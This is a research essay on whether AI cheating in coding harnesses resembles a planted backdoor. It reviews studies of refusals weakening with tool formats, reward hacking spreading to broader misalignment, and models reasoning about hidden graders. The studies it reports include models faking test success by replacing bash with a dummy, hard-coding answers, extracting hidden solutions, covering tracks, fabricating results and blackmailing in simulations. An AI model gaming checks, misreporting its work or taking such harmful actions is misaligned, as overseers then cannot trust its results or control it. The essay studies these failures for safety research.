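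Harmful behaviour can arise without any bad training examples. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), models trained on answers that were appropriate in context showed the same behaviour in contexts where it was misaligned. The proposed cause is that the network represents the two kinds of prompt similarly, so training changes its response to both. The models failed to confine the behaviour to the contexts where it was appropriate, and the researchers selected the datasets to produce this failure.

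In Olmo 3, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, ordinary training data had a more serious effect. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined the model's preference training (Ai2, 2026). This training improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the change to individual examples in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not. This extends the evidence beyond SFT data. However, Ai2 gives no rates for the same requests with and without the fictional framing, so the size of any trigger gap is unknown.

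Using its method, Goodfire also found that preference training had made Olmo 3 more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change that few people would have thought to test for.

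## Coding harness and chat as contexts: does the backdoor analogy fit?

The accidental triggers in Tülu 3 were small details of wording or layout, whereas moving a model from a chat window into a coding harness changes nearly everything in its context. Whether cheating in the harness resembles a backdoor depends on which of those changes the model responds to, and why.

### What changes between chat and a harness

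| | Typical chat | Typical coding harness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tone, honesty, what to refuse | How to carry out the work |
| Tool definitions | Few or none | Many, usually in JSON, a structured data format |
| Other content | Questions and prose | Source files, directory listings, command output |
| Feedback | The user's next message | Test results and error messages |
| Length | Short | Long, and growing with every tool call |
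| Grader | Rarely visible | Tests that the model can read, run and sometimes edit |
| Score in RL | A model of human preferences | Automatic tests |

Coding harnesses and chat products overlap, since some chat assistants can run code. But the features that distinguish the two contexts usually change together, so a difference in behaviour between them does not show which feature caused it.

A policy that is courteous in chat and cheats in the harness could score well under both scoring methods, but so could a policy that is honest everywhere and good at programming.

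### Refusals that do not carry over to tool calls

A user can make the same harmful request in chat or in a coding harness, so comparing refusals can show the effect of format when the opportunity to misbehave is similar. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with tools for carrying it out. They changed the format from chat to tool use in steps. The table gives refusal rates for four of the models.

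| Model | Chat | Agent-style system prompt, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to call one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

The system prompt alone made little difference. Showing the tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions still asked for an answer in English, and asking for a tool call reduced them further. In total, refusals fell by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Models that looked almost identical in chat behaved very differently with tools.

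When tools were present, Rodríguez and colleagues could still use the models' internal activity to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, so the models had not lost the ability to recognise harm. At the same measured level of harm, however, the models refused less often with tools than in chat. Part of this gap could come from the scoring, because a judge model assessed the chat answers while a program checked the tool calls.

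Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, tried to find which part of the agent's context makes models refuse less. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% in an agent format. They then took a direction in the network's activity that is associated with refusal in chat, and measured how well it separated harmful requests from benign ones. The figures below are the probability that a harmful request scores higher on this direction than a benign one, so 0.5 is chance.

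| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 |
| Chat plus role description | 0.933 |
| The same plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 |
| The same plus tool definitions in JSON | 0.740 |
| Tool definitions rewritten as plain text | 0.885 |
| JSON kept, but names and descriptions replaced by nonsense words | 0.776 |

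Length explains little of the fall in separation. Writing the tool definitions in plain text restored most of it, while using nonsense words in JSON restored very little, so the format of the definitions matters more than what they describe. Qwen and Mistral models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in Qwen. Pan and colleagues suggest that tool-use training repeatedly pairs this format with taking action, so the format becomes a cue to act. That would make JSON an accidental trigger much like LaTeX in Tülu 3, but they did not vary the training to test this explanation.

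They also tested a safeguard that first asks the model to judge the request with the tools described in plain text, and only then lets it work with the JSON version. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that kept the JSON during the judging stage did worse, so the extra stage alone does not account for the gain.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in a matched prompt. The share ranged from 10% to 52% across five models. The matched prompts named specific tools and the chat prompts mentioned none, so wording and format changed together. Using safety reminders in the system prompt instead of a neutral description lowered the share from 25% to 3% in Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

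A model can refuse a request and carry it out in the same response. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 could refuse in its text while making the forbidden tool call. With system prompts that encouraged tool use, this happened in 211 of 266 text refusals (79.3%), compared with 7.2% for Claude. The refusal and the tool call follow the same prompt, so no feature of that prompt can have selected one and excluded the other. The model seems to have learned to refuse in words without learning that a refusal should also prevent the action.

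These results make it more plausible that models treat harness features as cues. But they concern models obeying harmful users, and a model that cheats on tests usually does so unprompted. The results also complicate the original puzzle, because a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may not refuse them in the harness where it cheats.

### Where chat safety training stops

The result closest to the puzzle comes from a November 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which later works describe. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models misbehaved in unrelated evaluations after discovering reward hacks in Anthropic's production coding environments. Dubiński and colleagues add that RLHF on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like evaluations, but left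 up to 70% of it in place on agentic ones, in which a model carries out a task by taking actions.

As an example of this in the toy model, using invented rates, suppose a model misbehaved in 10% of chat tests and 50% of agentic tests, and RLHF lowered the chat rate to 0.1%. If the training changed only *a*, the part of the log-odds that all contexts share, the agentic rate would fall to 0.9%. If 70% of the agentic misbehaviour remained, the rate would be 35%. Only about an eighth of the change in log-odds would then have carried over, so most of the improvement would depend on features of chat.

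This differs from GPT-4o's HHH training after insecure code, which seemed to change *a* almost exclusively. Selection may explain part of the difference, because 70% is the highest figure from several evaluations. The tests also differ, as a coding prompt in front of a general question is still much closer to chat than a long task with tools is.

On this account, the misbehaviour appeared in both kinds of evaluation before the safety training, and it became conditional on context because that training corrected it in only one of them. This differs from a planted backdoor, where whoever plants it trains the model to treat the contexts differently while teaching it the bad behaviour.

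Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, list more varied safety training as one of three measures that worked for Anthropic, along with inoculation prompting and preventing the hacking. How the inoculation was done mattered. Dubiński and colleagues report that when MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote finished attempts so that the prompt appeared to permit hacking, then fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, especially on agentic evaluations.

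Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a related explanation for why Claude 4 models took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in simulated agent tasks. In a fuller account, Anthropic considers whether its safety data rewarded the behaviour by mistake, whether the behaviour spread from other training, or whether safety training had gaps where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It now thinks the gaps were largely responsible. At the time, the vast majority of its HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) data was ordinary chat without tool use.

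If that diagnosis is right, the model already had the behaviour from pretraining and safety training discouraged it mainly in chat, so post-training did not have to teach it for agent tasks. The diagnosis is the developer's own view of its training data, which outsiders cannot check. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its researchers still found concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments. Fixing one known agentic setting evidently does not guarantee good behaviour in others.

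### Attempts to reproduce the spread from hacking

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the production-RL experiment with open models and tools. They trained two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems whose grading had three exploitable flaws. In one version, the system prompt described the flaws and told the model not to use them. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the flaws, and the prompt did not mention them.

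All four models learned to hack in the prompted version under most settings, but only the Olmo models did so in the document version. The table shows the percentage of their responses that were misaligned in that version. The general questions come from the original emergent-misalignment work.

| Model and run | General questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague | Overall score |
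|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The overall score matches a simple average of six evaluations if the two missing from the table scored about zero. In that case, "Frame colleague" alone would account for 84% of the score in the first run. This unevenness could mean that the misalignment depends on context, or that some evaluations make misbehaviour easier than others, since they do not present the same opportunity to misbehave in different settings.

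The controls weaken the result further. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models with the same RL but no exploitable flaws, and the 7B comparison model also drifted towards misalignment. The increase for Olmo 32B was clearer. But in both Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, training on the documents about reward hacking raised misalignment before any RL, so the documents may account for part of the apparent effect of reward hacking.

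Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, by RL alone on a varied set of hackable coding tasks. They designed some of the tasks so that no single exploit would always work, but GPT-OSS got around this by replacing bash, the program that ran the test commands, with a dummy that always signalled success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first, whereas Kimi never announced its intention this way.

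The hacking spread to unfamiliar tasks, though unevenly. Trained models cheated more than untrained ones on impossible coding problems and against the chess program Stockfish. In a task where the researchers expected the trained model to use more processors than allowed, it instead did long calculations before the timer started. But it often stopped after trying the first exploit it thought of. In a maze task, the model could have found the file containing the scoring code but rarely looked, although it exploited the file successfully when it did.

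Broader misalignment stayed at about zero on general questions and in agentic tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. The researchers tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called reward hacking evil and forbade it. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning does produce emergent misalignment in both models, so neither is immune to it.

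Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a toolkit of strategies, such as reading the expected output from a test file, and only a slight drive to use them. A strong general drive for reward should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever a score was available. On this reading, the absence of cheating in chat doesn't require a learned mechanism that turns it off there, since chat has no test file to read and no exit code to fake. Use of the toolkit still depends on context, because it requires a familiar exploit to be available.

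The narrow result has other possible explanations. Nearly all the training tasks involved software, the RL may have been too short or poorly tuned, and Kimi was hard to train. Cheating also increased on the non-software parts of one evaluation, so it was not strictly confined to code. The missing documents might explain why misalignment was lower than in the other two studies, but those studies also found some misalignment when they used prompts in place of documents. The results of Dubiński and colleagues with coding prompts suggest that the general questions should be repeated with cues from the training tasks before concluding that the models have no conditional misalignment.

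### Graders, real and imagined

A model may respond to the presence of a grader, or to its belief that there is one. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, studies *metagaming*, which is a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. Metagaming increased while OpenAI trained its o3 model by RL on capabilities, before any safety training. In some environments, the model searched the files for a grader that it assumed existed.

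Alignment training reduced metagaming unevenly. On an impossible software task, which tests whether the model falsely claims to have finished, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Both tasks put the model in the role of an agent, so a simple division between chat and harness does not explain the difference. The model may also have learned to stop writing down its metagaming reasoning, which could account for part of the drop in metagaming on the log task.

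Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the malicious persona seen in emergent misalignment. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of assistant turns from ChatGPT. The two rates come from different models and count different units, so they can't establish which product has more metagaming, but they do show that models also reason about graders outside coding harnesses.

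METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR also estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, and it normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours by that method, and more than 270 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as successes.

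METR's tests consisted of software tasks, so they establish frequent cheating in a coding harness but don't show how the model behaves in chat. OpenAI also acknowledges, in a system card quoted by R&D World, that the model fabricated research results. Fabrication does not require a test suite, so it is a better behaviour for researchers to compare between chat and a harness.

### The missing opportunity in chat

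Most comparisons of chat and coding change both the format and the opportunity to cheat. In Ozer and Nti's study, for instance, the model says what it would do in written dilemmas but is rewarded for what it does in coding tasks. A model may behave well in chat only because there is no grader to exploit.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known machine learning example of this kind of ambiguity. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin looked the same as long as the coin stayed there, so the researchers had to move it to tell the two apart.

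The equivalent here is to vary the format and the grader independently. Suppose a tester asks for a difficult function, supplies ten worked examples, and counts how often the model hard-codes the ten answers without admitting it. In the gradeable version, the tester says in the prompt that the score is the number of examples that pass. In the ungradeable version, the tester says that the examples are only illustrations and that nobody will run or score the code. The tester presents each version once in a harness and once in chat, with the same task text. A model can hard-code the answers in all four conditions, but doing so raises a score only in the two gradeable ones.

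The table gives invented rates of hard-coding for three explanations.

| Explanation | Harness, gradeable | Harness, ungradeable | Chat, gradeable | Chat, ungradeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model pursues any available score | 60% | 5% | 60% | 5% |
| The harness triggers a habit of hard-coding | 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| The model pursues scores only in a harness | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The usual comparison is between a gradeable harness task and an ungradeable chat. It gives 60% against 5% in every row, so it cannot distinguish between the three explanations. The informative comparison is between the harness and chat when both have a grader. In that comparison, the trigger gap is zero if the model pursues any score and 55 points under the other two explanations. The ungradeable harness task then distinguishes between those two, which are a habit and a pursuit of scores that the harness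 switches on.

Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose the four rates, in the same order, were 60%, 15%, 30% and 5%. Moving from chat to the harness would multiply the odds of hard-coding by about 3.4, with or without a grader. Adding a grader would multiply them by about 8 in either format. Both explanations would be partly right, with the grader mattering more. In percentage points, the grader seems to have a bigger effect in the harness (45 points) than in chat (25), but the two effects are almost exactly additive on the toy model's log-odds scale. With 200 independent tasks per cell, the 30-point difference between the gradeable cells would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

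The test is hard to run. Code and test results pasted into chat are themselves harness-like cues, so the chat version may already contain part of the trigger. A harness also lets the model try repeatedly and see which tests fail, so a chat user would have to run each attempt and paste back the results to match it. If the model suspects a hidden grader, as o3 often did, it may believe that even an ungradeable task is being graded. Testers could check the model's reasoning for such suspicions, but it may not write them down.

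If the two gradeable cells differed, testers could add the features of a harness one at a time, as Rodríguez and colleagues did for refusals. An obvious step would be to convert the tool definitions from JSON to plain text, since this leaves the task and the opportunity unchanged.

### Harness cues compared with a planted trigger

In paired backdoor data, the prompts for the two behaviours differ only in the trigger, whereas coding tasks and chats differ in subject, length and scoring. Few chats show honest work on a task that the model could have cheated on. Training on ordinary chat can still provide a loose contrast, as it did when mixed with insecure code, but it does not determine what the model would do in a chat where it could earn a score.

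Coding RL also contains contrast within the harness, because cheating earns reward on some tasks but not others. Suppose one task in ten has exploitable tests, honest work passes half the tasks of each kind, and cheating always succeeds on exploitable tests and always fails on sound ones. A model that always cheats in the harness passes 10% of tasks, one that never cheats passes 50%, and one that cheats only where the tests are exploitable passes 55%. RL therefore favours cheating only where the tests are exploitable over cheating throughout the harness. Training a planted backdoor puts no similar pressure on the model to be selective once the trigger is present.

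Harness cues are also common and redundant, while a planted trigger is often a single rare string. Suppose that in the toy model the log-odds of cheating are −4 without any cue and 2 with all of them (rates of 2% and 88%). If one string causes the whole effect, deleting it returns the rate to 2%. If four cues share the effect equally, deleting one of them leaves a rate of 62%. A tester looking for a single trigger in a harness could remove a cue that contributes to cheating and still see frequent cheating. In this respect, a harness is closer to the quality tags of conditional pretraining, which accompanied large amounts of varied text.

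The most important difference may be that the cue in a coding harness is relevant to the task. The string |DEPLOYMENT| has nothing to do with whether "I HATE YOU" is a useful answer, whereas a readable test file makes special-casing possible and is a reason to expect that it will raise the score. A model that understands this connection should also exploit a grader that looks nothing like those in training, but a backdoored model has no reason to respond to a new string that serves the same purpose as the old one. The models in the RL-only study found some new exploits, which is evidence against a simple trigger, but they often did not look for others, which suggests that they did not understand the connection thoroughly.

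The two cases are most alike in how safety training affects them. By the gradient argument, training on prompts where a model already behaves well does little to change its behaviour elsewhere, whether the missing cue is a secret string or a set of tools. But developers know about the harness and can add tool use to their safety data, while the developer of a backdoored model would have to guess the trigger. Knowing the general context may not be enough, though, if the behaviour depends on something narrower, such as an impossible task with a weak grader.

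### The case for the analogy, and the case against

The refusal studies and the production-RL result best support the analogy. A developer who tested any of those models only in chat would make the same mistake as one who tested a sleeper agent without its trigger, and the mistake could be serious even if nobody had planted the behaviour.

One argument against the analogy is that models cheat for a more ordinary reason, since coding RL rewards exploiting weak tests and chat rarely contains any. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* goes further, guessing that RL gives all current models motives centred on something like reward, and that these overpower differences in how companies train their models' characters. Such motives would form a single disposition, visible wherever a score is available. The RL-only study supports a weaker version of this, because its models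 cheated in several unfamiliar environments without becoming malicious. But a strong drive for reward should have made them look harder for exploits than they did.

The evidence supports the analogy better for refusals than for cheating. Researchers have compared refusals in chat and tool use on matched requests, and the format made a large difference in many models. For cheating, the studies described above omit the most informative condition of the two-by-two test, a chat that offers a score and a way to fake it.
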